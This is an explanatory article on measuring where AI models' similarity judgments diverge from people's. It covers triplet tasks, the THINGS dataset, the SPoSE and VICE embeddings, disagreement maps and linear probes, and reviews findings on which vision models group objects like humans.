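# Using human–model disagreement on similarity judgments to find flawed concepts in AI models

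## Similarity judgments and what they say about concepts

A similarity judgment is an answer to a question about how alike things are, such as how close a wolf is to a dog on a scale from one to seven, or which of three animals is least like the other two. Psychologists have collected these judgments since the 1950s as indirect evidence about concepts. People cannot simply report how they organize their knowledge, but the way they group things reveals some of that organization. Researchers now ask AI models the same questions and compare their answers with people's. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys this work under the name "representational alignment", the degree to which two systems agree on which items are similar.

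When asked to pick the odd one out from photographs of a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) attribute the models' choice to superficial features such as background color and texture. They found similar mismatches in many models, both image classifiers and models trained without labels. Many triplets show no such mismatch. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and models both pick the cake. Given lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle, people disagree among themselves, so there is no single human answer to compare with a model's.

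A standard test of an image classifier would miss the mismatch over the fox, because it checks the name the model gives each picture and never compares one class with another. A model could name all three animals correctly and still place the fox nearer to the starfish than to the cat. Lampinen and Greff give the example of a system that recognizes hundreds of makes and models of car but misses what a car has in common with an airplane (both are large vehicles made mostly of metal). Even on a single set of pictures, a model can be more accurate than people without making human-like errors. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) had 45 models name objects from filled silhouettes. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those 34 overlapped with people in which silhouettes they got wrong as much as people overlap with one another.

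### Representations and cosine similarity

A representation, or embedding, is the list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that stands for an item, such as a picture, inside a model. If we treat the numbers as coordinates, each picture is a point in a space. Two pictures of sheep should be close together, while a picture of a sheep and a picture of a cake should be far apart.

The usual way to compare two representations x and y is their cosine similarity:

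cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the length of each list, where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of x's squared entries. Because of this division, only the proportions among the numbers affect the result. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

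Suppose a model represents each picture with two numbers, one for fur and one for a sandy background. The fox is (1, 3), the starfish is (0, 2) and the cat is (3, 1). The cosine is 0.95 for fox and starfish, 0.60 for fox and cat, and 0.32 for starfish and cat. Fox and starfish are the closest pair, so the cat is the odd one out. Multiplying every fur number by five raises the cosine for fox and cat to 0.89 and lowers the one for fox and starfish to 0.51, which makes the starfish the odd one out. The original representation already contained the information about fur but gave it too little weight. A model can name every animal correctly with either set of weights.

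Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, obtain a model's answer in this way. They compute the cosine for each pair of pictures in a triplet, find the pair with the highest, and take the remaining picture as the model's choice. The share of triplets on which that choice matches the human one is the model's odd-one-out accuracy. This method requires a model's internal activations, which outsiders cannot access for most commercial systems. The alternative is to prompt the model, as Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) did in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. They gave each language model three words and asked which of two was more similar to the third. A prompt also tests whether the model can turn what it represents into an answer, and some cannot. None of the seven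 small open vision-language models that Athreya and Malladi prompted did better on object triplets than a strategy of guessing by position.

### Ways of asking people

The most direct method is to show a person two items and ask for a similarity rating on a numerical scale. Because people rate each pair separately, the ratings can record patterns that no spatial map could reproduce. But n items make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012), in *Inverse MDS*, count 45 ratings for ten items and 4,950 for a hundred, and a set of 1,854 items would need about 1.7 million. Two raters may also give different numbers to the same degree of similarity, and a single rater's standard may drift over a long session because the earlier ratings are no longer in view. Fatigue makes this drift worse, according to *Similarity ratings for basic-level categories*, a study of rock images.

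Arranging items on a screen is faster. The person drags pictures around until the distances between them reflect how different they are, so each placement expresses a judgment about several other pictures at once. Because a screen is flat, items that differ in three or more independent ways will not all fit at the right distances. Kriegeskorte and Mur address this by having the person make several arrangements. The person first places the whole set, then an algorithm brings back smaller groups, often items that were placed close together, and the person spreads those over the full screen. Combining the distances from all the arrangements gives an estimate for every pair. Ratings and arrangements both give graded similarities for a single person, an advantage highlighted in *Perceived similarity as a window into representations of integrated sentence meaning*.

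In the odd-one-out triplet task, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. Because the task has no rating scale, two people who would use a seven-point scale quite differently can still give the same answer, so researchers can pool choices from thousands of people. Muttenthaler and colleagues add in their 2022 comparison that people don't need to be able to tell how similar two things seem to them, only which pair is the most similar.

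Each answer in this task provides less detail. Choosing one item out of three does not give a similarity score, and *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) notes that triplets, unlike arrangements, do not naturally produce a table of similarities for all pairs. Researchers have to fit a statistical model to many answers, which can also recover concept dimensions, or interpretable properties such as "animal-related". However, *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) explains that each answer contains two comparisons. Someone who rejects the starfish implies that the fox is more like the cat than like the starfish, and that the cat is more like the fox than like the starfish.

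The third item also sets the context for comparing the other two. *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tomato, which may go with milk when the remaining item is a table, because both are food. When the other items are a lipstick and a rock, the tomato may go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both. Drawing the third item at random from a wide range of objects averages over such contexts. However, some theorists deny that similarity is a fixed distance at all, as *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) describes.

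In the anchored triplet task, one item is fixed and the person picks which of two others is more like it. *Material fictions*, a study of how people perceive materials in computer-generated images, put the fixed image in the center and had participants choose the left or the right one. Pooling works as well here as with odd-one-out choices. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, speculate that the anchor changes the judgment, because a person may compare the other two items only on the anchor's most prominent feature, whereas an odd-one-out choice requires comparing all three pairs. Studdiford and colleagues, however, treat the two tasks as equivalent and report that they lead to comparable structures. They rely on this when they compare models' anchored answers with people's odd-one-out answers. Their evidence concerns the overall shape of the similarity space, so the two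 tasks could still give different results for a single concept.

### The THINGS data

Much of the research on human–model disagreement uses one set of human judgments, collected with photographs from THINGS. This database contains more than 26,000 photographs of 1,854 object concepts, each a concrete thing with a common name in American English. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers collected the judgments. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid piecework, saw three photographs side by side and clicked on the odd one out. The researchers told them to focus on the object but did not specify what makes an object odd. Workers earned ten cents for every twenty triplets, and the median answer took just under three seconds.

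The first set held 1.46 million answers from 5,301 workers. The team later brought the raw total to 5.5 million. It then discarded about 15 percent of these, which came from workers who clicked too fast, answered too repetitively or reported more than three different ages. This left 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people. The 1,854 concepts make about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the first set covers only about 0.14 percent of them and the larger one about 0.44 percent.

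That is less of a problem than it seems, because the aim is to learn how similar pairs are, and there are only 1.7 million pairs. Hebart and colleagues chose triplets that sampled the pairs about equally often, and the average pair appears eight times in the final data. Zheng and colleagues fitted a model to an early version of the first set and predicted people's choices on new triplets with 63.7 percent accuracy. The sample is also limited to workers in the United States, and Muttenthaler and colleagues remark in the *VICE* paper that a chef might classify food differently from a lay person.

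### Chance level and noise ceiling

Whether 63.7 percent is a good score depends on the worst and best scores a predictor could get. The lower limit is 33.3 percent, the rate at which random guessing would match a person's answer, because a triplet has three possible answers.

The upper limit, called the noise ceiling, is well below 100 percent because people disagree with one another. Nearly everyone rejects the candelabra when it appears with a cat and a dog, but people may disagree about which item to reject from a knife, a table and a candelabra. To estimate the ceiling, the THINGS team collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. If 20 of 25 people reject the same item, the best prediction is that item, and it will match a randomly chosen person's answer 80 percent of the time. If the answers split nine, eight and eight, the best prediction will match only 36 percent of the time.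 The ceiling is the average, over all the triplets, of the share of people who gave the most common answer. The team put it at 67.22 percent, give or take 1.04 points. This estimate is slightly high because, with only 25 answers per triplet, one item will usually get more than a third of the votes even when people in general are evenly split. The model that Zheng and colleagues fitted had therefore covered about nine tenths of the distance from chance to the ceiling, while a model that scores 50 percent has covered about half.

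"Noise" is a slightly misleading word for the disagreement between people that sets the ceiling. Hebart and colleagues showed some workers the same triplets twice within a session and estimated a ceiling of 86.3 percent within one person, compared with 67.7 to 68.9 percent between people. The repeats came after only 16 to 20 other triplets, so memory may have inflated the within-person figure, and the team treats it as an upper bound. Even so, a good part of the disagreement probably reflects lasting differences between people rather than careless clicking.

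The ceiling also depends on the triplets. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected a separate set of judgments called *Levels*. Agreement among people was 61.9 percent on comparisons among broadly different things and 89.2 percent on triplets that test the boundary of a category. A model that scores 62 percent on both would match people on the broad comparisons and fall far behind them on the boundaries, which is a reason to distrust any single overall score. Some of the team's retrained models exceeded the ceiling on the broad comparisons, reaching 68.6 percent, because they were scored against the majority's answer, which is easier to match than one person's.

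### When a difference is a defect

If a model falls well short of the ceiling on some group of concepts, its judgments about those concepts differ from people's. That difference alone doesn't show that anything is wrong with the model, because a triplet need not have a correct answer, as the *VICE* paper also observes.

*CogGym* (2026), a collection of psychology experiments rerun on AI models, contains a clear case of a harmless difference, in which the models disagreed with people but were not mistaken. In the number game, a person sees a few numbers that follow some hidden concept and judges whether another number is likely to belong. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, only 18 percent of participants thought 41 was likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each accepted 41 in all ten of their runs, reasoning that all the numbers were odd. People seem to hedge between that rule and a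 looser sense that the numbers are in the teens and thirties. The human sample was only 11 people, and the researchers picked the trial because the gap was wide.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues examined a standard image classifier that represented lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar texture, color or background. If such a model is given a single picture of a lizard as its example of "animal" and sorts new pictures by their closeness to it, it will include some plants and leave out some animals. After the researchers retrained the model on human-like judgments, it represented lizards closer to other animals, and they report that it generalized better from examples of this kind.

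The lizard grouping is a conceptual defect in the sense used here, meaning a grouping in a model that differs from people's and makes the model act wrongly on some inputs. Similarity judgments can show that the groupings differ, but showing that the difference causes wrong actions takes a separate test of the model's behavior. Closer agreement with people also doesn't guarantee better behavior. The 2023 survey of representational alignment cites a result in which models very close to people and models very far from them both learned well from a few examples, while those in between did worse. And where people themselves group things badly, comparing similarity judgments won't reveal the flaw in a model that groups them the same way.

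Human–model disagreement is therefore at most a reason to investigate a concept further. It takes fairly little effort to collect, and it can point to particular concepts where a label test would show no problem. The question is whether these investigations find conceptual defects often enough to justify the effort, and whether they could find the ones that matter for safety before a developer releases the model.

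## From triplet answers to a concept-by-concept map

A disagreement map shows how far an AI model's judgments differ from people's on each concept, so that researchers can see which concepts to investigate. To make one, they need people's answers to many triplets, the AI model's answers to the same triplets, and a list of the concepts that people's answers depend on. A statistical model infers this list from the human answers.

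### The model's answer as a probability

Most people asked to pick the odd one out of a lizard, a dog and a fern would probably choose the fern, because the other two are animals. Suppose a model's cosine similarities are 0.42 for lizard and dog, 0.61 for lizard and fern, and 0.20 for dog and fern. (All numbers for this triplet are invented.) Lizard and fern are the closest pair, so the model's odd one out is the dog.

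This answer doesn't show how close the decision was. Zheng and colleagues therefore turn similarities into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. If Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of items i and j, the probability of choosing i and j as the most similar pair in a triplet is

p(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the three probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the exponentials are 1.52 for lizard and dog, 1.84 for lizard and fern, and 1.22 for dog and fern, so the probabilities are about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The model would pick the dog as the odd one out 40 percent of the time and the fern, which people chose, 33 percent of the time. The formula allows for variation in people's answers, but it doesn't separate one person's inconsistency from disagreement between people.

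The three probabilities are close together because cosines cover a narrow range. Even if two items were identical and the third was their exact opposite, the formula would give the identical pair a probability of only 0.79. Zheng and colleagues avoid this limit by using the dot product, which is the cosine formula without the division by the lengths. It can grow large enough to make a choice almost certain. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, instead divide every similarity by a temperature before applying the formula. At a temperature of 0.1, the probabilities in the lizard example become 0.13, 0.86 and 0.01. Avitan and Golan set the temperature separately for each model so that its simulated answers vary as much as people's do. The temperature doesn't affect odd-one-out accuracy, because it never changes which pair is the most probable.

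How closely a model matches people's similarity judgments depends on which layer of the network researchers take the numbers from. In their 2022 comparison of vision models, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that earlier layers matched people's judgments less closely than the last ones. In ordinary image classifiers, the final layer, which holds a score for each label, was a closer match than the layer before it. For each classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, the team reported whichever of these two layers did better. A grouping that looks wrong in one layer may therefore look right in another, so a disagreement map is valid only for the layer it came from.

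### Scores for a whole set of items

Odd-one-out accuracy sums up agreement by counting matching choices. Several other scores compare the similarities of all the pairs in a set.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the correlation between people's similarities and the model's across all pairs of concepts. Suppose people's similarities are 0.80 for lizard and dog, 0.15 for lizard and fern, and 0.05 for dog and fern. The model also ranks dog and fern as the least similar pair but swaps the order of the other two. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs, is then 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

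Procrustes R² measures how closely two systems' similarities match when each system's are drawn as a map with every item as a point. The method rotates, reflects and rescales one map until its points lie as close as possible to the matching points on the other, and the score is the share of variation the two maps have in common. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, used it to compare three human maps of the same 30 concepts, made from feature lists, anchored triplets and similarity ratings. The maps shared 72 to 96 percent of their variation, even though the feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other judgments from English speakers in the United States.

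Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from a table of the dot products between all pairs of items. It shifts each system's table so that every row and column averages zero, and then takes the cosine between the two tables, as if each were one long list of numbers:

CKA(K, L) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here K and L are the shifted tables, ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes measures like CKA as tests of whether a restricted kind of linear transformation could turn one set of representations into the other. Researchers estimate CKA in several ways, and Muttenthaler and colleagues warn in their 2023 survey that the choice of estimator can change the score considerably.

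A model that does well on one of these scores may do badly on another. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) tested several goals that researchers call concept alignment and found that optimizing for one did not reliably achieve the others.

None of the scores shows which concept is flawed. *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.55 between people and VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. A network that is slightly wrong about everything could have that score, and so could one that is right about most concepts and badly wrong about a few. A single concept also has little effect on the overall score. If a concept decides 2 percent of the triplets, a model that gets all of them wrong lowers its accuracy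 by only two points.

RSA has the same weakness. In *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) built artificial similarity tables from known properties, added noise, and checked whether RSA could detect each property. RSA often missed properties that accounted for little of the variation.

The choice of items can make this problem worse. Half of the 30 concepts in the study by Suresh and colleagues were tools, and the other half were reptiles and amphibians. In people's maps, the two halves were far apart, and most of the structure within each half was faint. A model that separated tools from reptiles but confused snakes with crocodiles could probably still score well.

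Even when a model judges similarity correctly, it may do so for the wrong reason. Mahner, Lam and colleagues point out that a dog may be more similar to a cow than to a car because dogs and cows are both animals, because both are natural, or because of their size or shape. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to break similarity down into properties.

### SPoSE

Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE), the method of Zheng and colleagues, gives every object a list of numbers and adjusts them until the softmax formula predicts people's answers as well as possible. Each position in the list is a dimension. For the lizard triplet, the result might look like this:

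| | Animal-related | Green | Plant-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dog | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fern | 0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The dot product is 1.80 for lizard and dog (1.2 × 1.5), 0.45 for lizard and fern (0.5 × 0.9), and 0 for dog and fern. The softmax formula turns these into probabilities of 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12, so SPoSE would predict that 70 percent of people pick the fern as the odd one out.

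The method finds the table X that minimizes

−Σ log p(chosen pair | X) + λ Σ |xᵢⱼ|, with every xᵢⱼ ≥ 0

The first sum runs over all the triplets and is small when the formula gives a high probability to the pairs that people chose. The second sum adds up all the numbers in the table, which penalizes every number above zero. The constant λ sets the size of that penalty, and Zheng and colleagues picked the value that best predicted answers they had held back from the fitting.

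The penalty makes the table sparse, so most objects have a value at or near zero on most dimensions. Each dimension then applies to a limited group of objects, and people can usually name it by looking at the objects with the highest values. Banning negative numbers also makes dimensions easier to name, because objects can then become more similar only through properties they share. If negative numbers were allowed, a car and a spoon could both have −1 on the animal dimension, and the product of the two values would make them more similar because neither is an animal.

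Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions. Fitting shrank many of them almost to zero, and the team discarded those with an average value below 0.02, leaving 49. A typical object had values above zero on 14 of these. When the team repeated the fitting from 11 other random starting points, about 39 dimensions matched closely between any two runs, so roughly a fifth of the 49 depended on the starting point.

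The dimensions also predicted people's choices in comparisons that were not used to fit them. The team chose 48 objects from different categories and refitted SPoSE without any triplet that contained two of them. The refitted dimensions predicted 59 percent of people's choices among those 48 objects, compared with 43 percent for the best text-derived word representation.

### VICE

The cutoff of 0.02 in SPoSE is arbitrary. Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings (VICE), which Muttenthaler and colleagues developed to replace SPoSE, instead keeps track of how certain each number is. In place of a single value, it stores a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It finds the curves that minimize

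E[ (1/n) (log q(X) − log p(X)) − (1/n) Σ log p(chosen pair | X) ]

Here n is the number of triplets, q(X) is the probability of a table X under the fitted bell curves, and p(X) is its probability under a prior, which is an assumption about what tables look like before any data. E is the average over tables drawn at random from the curves. The formula replaces negative draws with zero when it predicts choices. As in SPoSE, the last term rewards good predictions. The first part keeps the curves close to the prior unless the answers provide evidence for moving away from it, and it matters less as the number of answers grows.

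The prior mixes two bell curves centered on zero: a narrow one (the "spike") for properties that don't apply to an object, and a wide one (the "slab") for properties that do. This lets VICE model whether a property applies separately from how strongly it applies, whereas the penalty in SPoSE shrinks all values, including the large ones.

VICE keeps a dimension only if more than five objects each have at least a 95 percent probability of a value above zero on it, after a correction for testing many objects at once. The fitting ends when the number of remaining dimensions has stayed the same for 500 passes through the data.

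Under this rule, a concept that applies to only five of the items can't appear as a dimension, however strongly people feel about it. Anyone checking a particular concept therefore has to include enough examples of it in the set.

On the first set of THINGS answers, VICE predicted new choices about as well as SPoSE. It needed fewer dimensions (44 on average, against 52), and a larger share of them reappeared from one random start to another (87 percent, against 81). With only 5 percent of the answers, VICE predicted much better than SPoSE, which did barely better than guessing.

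The team also derived a formula for how many answers guarantee that VICE or SPoSE will do nearly as well on new triplets as on the ones used for fitting. For m objects and d dimensions, with the settings they suggest, keeping the difference within ten percentage points requires about 50 × (1.6 × m × d + 7) answers. That comes to 6.7 million for 1,854 objects and 45 dimensions, and about 160,000 for 100 objects and 20 dimensions. These are worst-case figures, and VICE worked well with far fewer answers.

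Neither method yields a definitive list of human concepts. SPoSE found 49 dimensions in the first set of THINGS answers and 66 in the full set, and VICE found 45 and 68. A newer method from Mahner, Lam and colleagues, similarity-based representation factorization, uses a table of similarities instead of individual choices. To make the table from triplets, they count how often people kept a pair together. A pair that appeared in eight triplets and stayed together in six gets a similarity of (6 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.7. The method then looks for a sparse, non-negative table W whose dot products reproduce these similarities. It also accepts similarities computed from a network's activations, so researchers can apply it to both people and models.

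### Sorting triplets by concept

With a list of human dimensions, researchers can work out which concept each triplet tests. In their 2022 comparison, Muttenthaler and colleagues first kept only the triplets for which VICE predicted the human answer correctly. For each triplet, they added together the values of the two items that people had kept together on each dimension, then assigned the triplet to the dimension with the highest total. For lizard and dog, the totals are 2.7 for "animal-related", 0.5 for "green" and 0 for "plant-related", so the triplet counts as a test of the animal concept. The model in the example chose the dog as the odd one out, so it made an error on that concept. The share of correct answers within each dimension gives one row of the disagreement map.

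Keeping only the triplets that VICE predicts correctly raises the highest possible score from about 67 percent to 100 percent, because VICE would get all of them right. But this filter discards more than a third of the answers, including any that depend on a concept VICE failed to find. It also keeps some triplets on which people disagree. If people split almost evenly and the one recorded answer happens to match VICE's prediction, a model that gives another common answer is still marked wrong. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore separately examined triplets on which VICE predicts that people strongly agree, and many models made errors there too.

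The rule can also assign a triplet to the wrong concept, because it adds values where the similarity formula multiplies them. Suppose two animals both score 1.0 on "animal-related", but one scores 2.4 on "green" and the other scores 0. The totals are 2.0 for "animal-related" and 2.4 for "green", so the rule treats the triplet as a test of "green". But "green" adds nothing to the pair's similarity, because 2.4 × 0 is 0.

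Some rows of the map are based on much less data than others. An accuracy of 50 percent has a standard error of about five percentage points with 100 triplets and half a point with 10,000. Researchers can also score single items instead of concepts. Each THINGS object appears in about 7,600 of the 4.7 million answers, which is enough to check whether a model is inaccurate on a single object, such as a lizard.

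### Matching human and model dimensions

Sorting shows that a model does badly on a concept, but not what it does instead. To find out, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues computed VGG-16's answers to 20 million triplets of photographs and fitted VICE to those answers, as they did with 4.7 million answers from people. This produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. They then paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most strongly, and looked for images with a high value on one and a low value on the other.

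If the network made the mistake in the lizard example, the lizard would have a high value on people's animal dimension and a low value on the network's version of it. Images with the opposite pattern would show what the network's dimension includes besides animals. In VGG-16, these included images of cages and mesh.

Every human dimension has a best match, even if the network has nothing like it, so a pairing alone proves little. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models with one another in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, and took two precautions that would also suit comparisons with people. They paired the dimensions one to one, choosing the set of pairs with the highest total similarity, so that no two dimensions shared a match. They also measured how much agreement remained after they shuffled the images at random, because even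 unrelated lists of non-negative numbers have some similarity.

A weak match may still mean either that the network lacks the concept or that it spreads the concept over several dimensions. For example, the network might split animals into one dimension for mammals and another for birds, each of which only partly matches the human dimension for animals. One-to-one pairing would make a split concept look worse than it is.

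### Deleting dimensions one at a time

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues also measured how much each dimension contributes to a single choice. They removed one dimension from all three items, recomputed the softmax probabilities, and repeated this for every dimension. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, give the formula they used to do the same with the 66 SPoSE dimensions:

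Δ = |p(i, j) − p′(i, j)|

Here i and j are the pair that people kept together, p is the probability with all the dimensions, and p′ is the probability with one dimension deleted. The dimension with the largest Δ counts as the main reason for the choice. E and colleagues turned these reasons into written explanations and used them to train models that process images and text.

In the lizard example, the full table gives lizard and dog a probability of 0.70. Without the animal dimension this drops to 0.28, a change of 0.42. Without "green" it rises to 0.75, a change of 0.05, and without "plant-related" it stays the same. People's choice therefore depends mainly on the animal dimension. The formula ignores whether the probability rises or falls, so Δ doesn't show that greenness worked against the choice. On other triplets, the dimension with the largest Δ could be one that made people's answer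 less likely.

Deleting dimensions can reveal a kind of disagreement that sorting misses. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues found many triplets on which people and the network gave the same answer for different reasons. For example, a model might pick the fern as the odd one out because the lizard and the dog both stand on sand. That answer would count as correct when measuring odd-one-out accuracy, but the model could fail if the background changed.

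The deletions change the table fitted to the answers, not the network itself, so they show which dimensions statistically explain the choices. To check that the dimensions reflected real properties of the images, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues altered the color, shape or background of some pictures and predicted the new dimension values from the network's activations. The values mostly changed as expected. Deletion can also understate the importance of a dimension that overlaps with another, because removing one has little effect while the other remains.

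The three procedures also differ in how much they require from the model. Sorting requires only the model's answers, so researchers can use it on a system they can only prompt. To match dimensions, or to find the reasons behind a model's own choices, researchers need enough answers to fit a separate table for the model.

### The linear probe

A disagreement map shows where a model departs from people, but the remedy depends on whether the model lacks the relevant information or merely gives it the wrong weight. In the earlier example of the fox, the starfish and the cat, multiplying the fur number by five was enough to make the model agree with people. A linear probe searches for such a change automatically. It is a square table of weights, W, that turns each representation x into a new one, Wx, in which every number is a weighted sum of the old ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues compute similarities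 from the new representations,

Sᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ) · (Wxⱼ)

and choose the W that minimizes

−(1/n) Σ log p(chosen pair) + λ‖W‖²

The first term again rewards good predictions of people's choices, and the second penalizes large weights. The team tested each probe on triplets containing only objects not used in fitting, so the probe could not succeed by memorizing particular objects.

If the probe removes the human–model disagreement on a concept, the model probably had the information but gave it the wrong weight. The 2023 survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues describes an extreme case, in which one system uses 99 percent of its neurons for signal A and 1 percent for signal B, while another does the reverse. RSA would rate the two systems as very different even though they contain the same information, whereas regression would rate them as identical because it can adjust the weights.

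Wrong weighting can still be a conceptual defect, because a program that relies on the model's similarities uses the original weights, not the probe's.

If a gap remains after probing, the information may be missing from the model's representations. For example, if the model represents the lizard and the fern with exactly the same numbers, no W can separate them, because every W turns both into the same new numbers.

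The information may also be present in a form that a linear transformation can't use. Suppose a model represents two animals as (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two plants as (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for both animals and −1 for both plants, so the representation distinguishes animals from plants. But the two animals' vectors are opposites and stay opposites under any W, so a linear probe can never make them similar. Muttenthaler and colleagues list the lack of nonlinear probes as a limitation of their 2022 comparison.

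A gap may also remain because people don't use fixed weights. As *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* recounts, Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can match human judgments very well if the weight of each dimension can vary with the context. A probe applies the same weights to every triplet, so it may fail on a concept that matters to people only in some contexts, even if the model represents that concept well.

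Rare concepts are also a problem because the probe is fitted to all the triplets at once, and improving a concept that decides few of them does little for the overall fit. In a separate test, Muttenthaler and colleagues used linear regression to predict each VICE dimension from the networks' representations. The predictions were good for the dimensions that mattered most to people's choices and got worse as importance fell. The networks may lack information about minor concepts, but there may also be too little human data on these concepts to fit them well.

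A closed gap also calls for caution, because a probe is very flexible. The VGG-16 layer that researchers usually use has 4,096 numbers, so W has almost 17 million weights, more than three times the number of answers in the THINGS data. To test how this flexibility affects comparisons between models, Avitan and Golan fitted probes to 20 vision models and used each fitted model to generate artificial answers. They then fitted new probes for all 20 models to each set of answers. Even with millions of triplets, the model that had generated the answers predicted them best less than 80 percent of the time.

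Fitting had made the models hard to tell apart, partly because the probes changed which items were close together. A high score after probing is therefore weak evidence that a model's own concepts resemble people's, so a disagreement map should show each concept's score before and after probing. If a model scores 60 percent on animal-related triplets at first and 95 percent with a probe, wrong weighting is the more likely explanation for the low first score. If the probe raises the score only to 65 percent, the model may not distinguish animals from plants well enough for any reweighting to help.

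## Where image models group things differently from people

Before 2022, most comparisons between image models and people used a dozen networks or fewer and one or two hundred pictures. In November 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues published a much larger comparison. They scored more than 70 networks against the first set of THINGS answers to find out whether networks that are better at naming what a picture shows also group things more like people do.

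### Accuracy and agreement with people

Across all the networks, accuracy on ImageNet was almost unrelated to odd-one-out accuracy, with a correlation of 0.099. AlexNet, a classifier from the early 2010s, labels 57 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly and picks the same odd one out as people in 50 percent of triplets. ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer (a later type of network), labels 75 percent correctly but agrees with people on only 37 percent of triplets, a little above the 33 percent expected from guessing.

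The team made 50,000 triplets from CIFAR-100, a collection of small labeled pictures sorted into 20 broad groups. Each triplet had two pictures from one group and one from another. On this task, models' odd-one-out accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with their ImageNet accuracy. Better classifiers were therefore better at finding the odd one out when group labels determined the answer, so the triplet format does not explain why they are no better at matching people's choices.

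The training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimize, did make a difference. The team compared versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, trained with different objectives. One version used label smoothing, which treats every wrong label as very slightly right, and matched people on 45.8 percent of triplets. Another used cosine softmax, which scores each label by its cosine similarity to the picture, and matched people on 52.8 percent. Both name about 78 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, so testing them on labels alone would not reveal this difference.

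Changing the design while keeping the objective fixed had little effect on triplet scores. Inception-V1 scored 50.4 percent and NASNet-L 51.7, although NASNet-L is seven points more accurate on ImageNet. The number of parameters made no difference. These results come from convolutional networks, an older family than vision transformers. Most of the transformers trained on ImageNet scored only 37 to 42 percent, but their objectives and settings also differed, so it is unclear whether their design was responsible.

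Networks that learn without labels fit the same pattern. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 learn to represent two altered copies of one picture similarly and different pictures differently. They matched people on 47 to 48 percent of triplets. Barlow Twins and SwAV don't contrast different pictures this way, and they matched people on about 42 percent, despite being better classifiers.

Training data also mattered, but mainly after the team had fitted a linear probe. One large version of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions, scored 46.7 percent without a probe, below the much older VGG-16's 52.1 percent. With a probe, CLIP scored 60.6 percent and VGG-16 scored 55.9 percent. CLIP's representations evidently contained more of the information people use to judge similarity, but their original weighting obscured it.

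The team fitted the probes only to THINGS, but the probes also substantially improved agreement on two other sets of judgments, in which people had arranged 118 and 144 pictures on a screen. This suggests that the gains are not just overfitting, which was a concern because a probe has many free weights.

After probing, nearly all the caption-trained networks scored between 60 and 61.5 percent, as did a very large classifier trained on about three billion of Google's labeled pictures. The best ImageNet networks reached about 57 percent. VICE, which learns directly from people's answers, gets 64 percent, and the noise ceiling is about 67. The caption-trained networks' scores hardly differed, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that more data alone was unlikely to close the gap.

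### Strong and weak concepts

The team then sorted the triplets by the 45 concept dimensions that VICE had found. They reported that networks represent food and animals well, and sports-related and royal objects poorly. The claim about animals is true of the information in the networks, but not of the similarities they produce by default. Without a probe, ImageNet networks did clearly worse than the others on one of the animal dimensions, while caption-trained networks did well.

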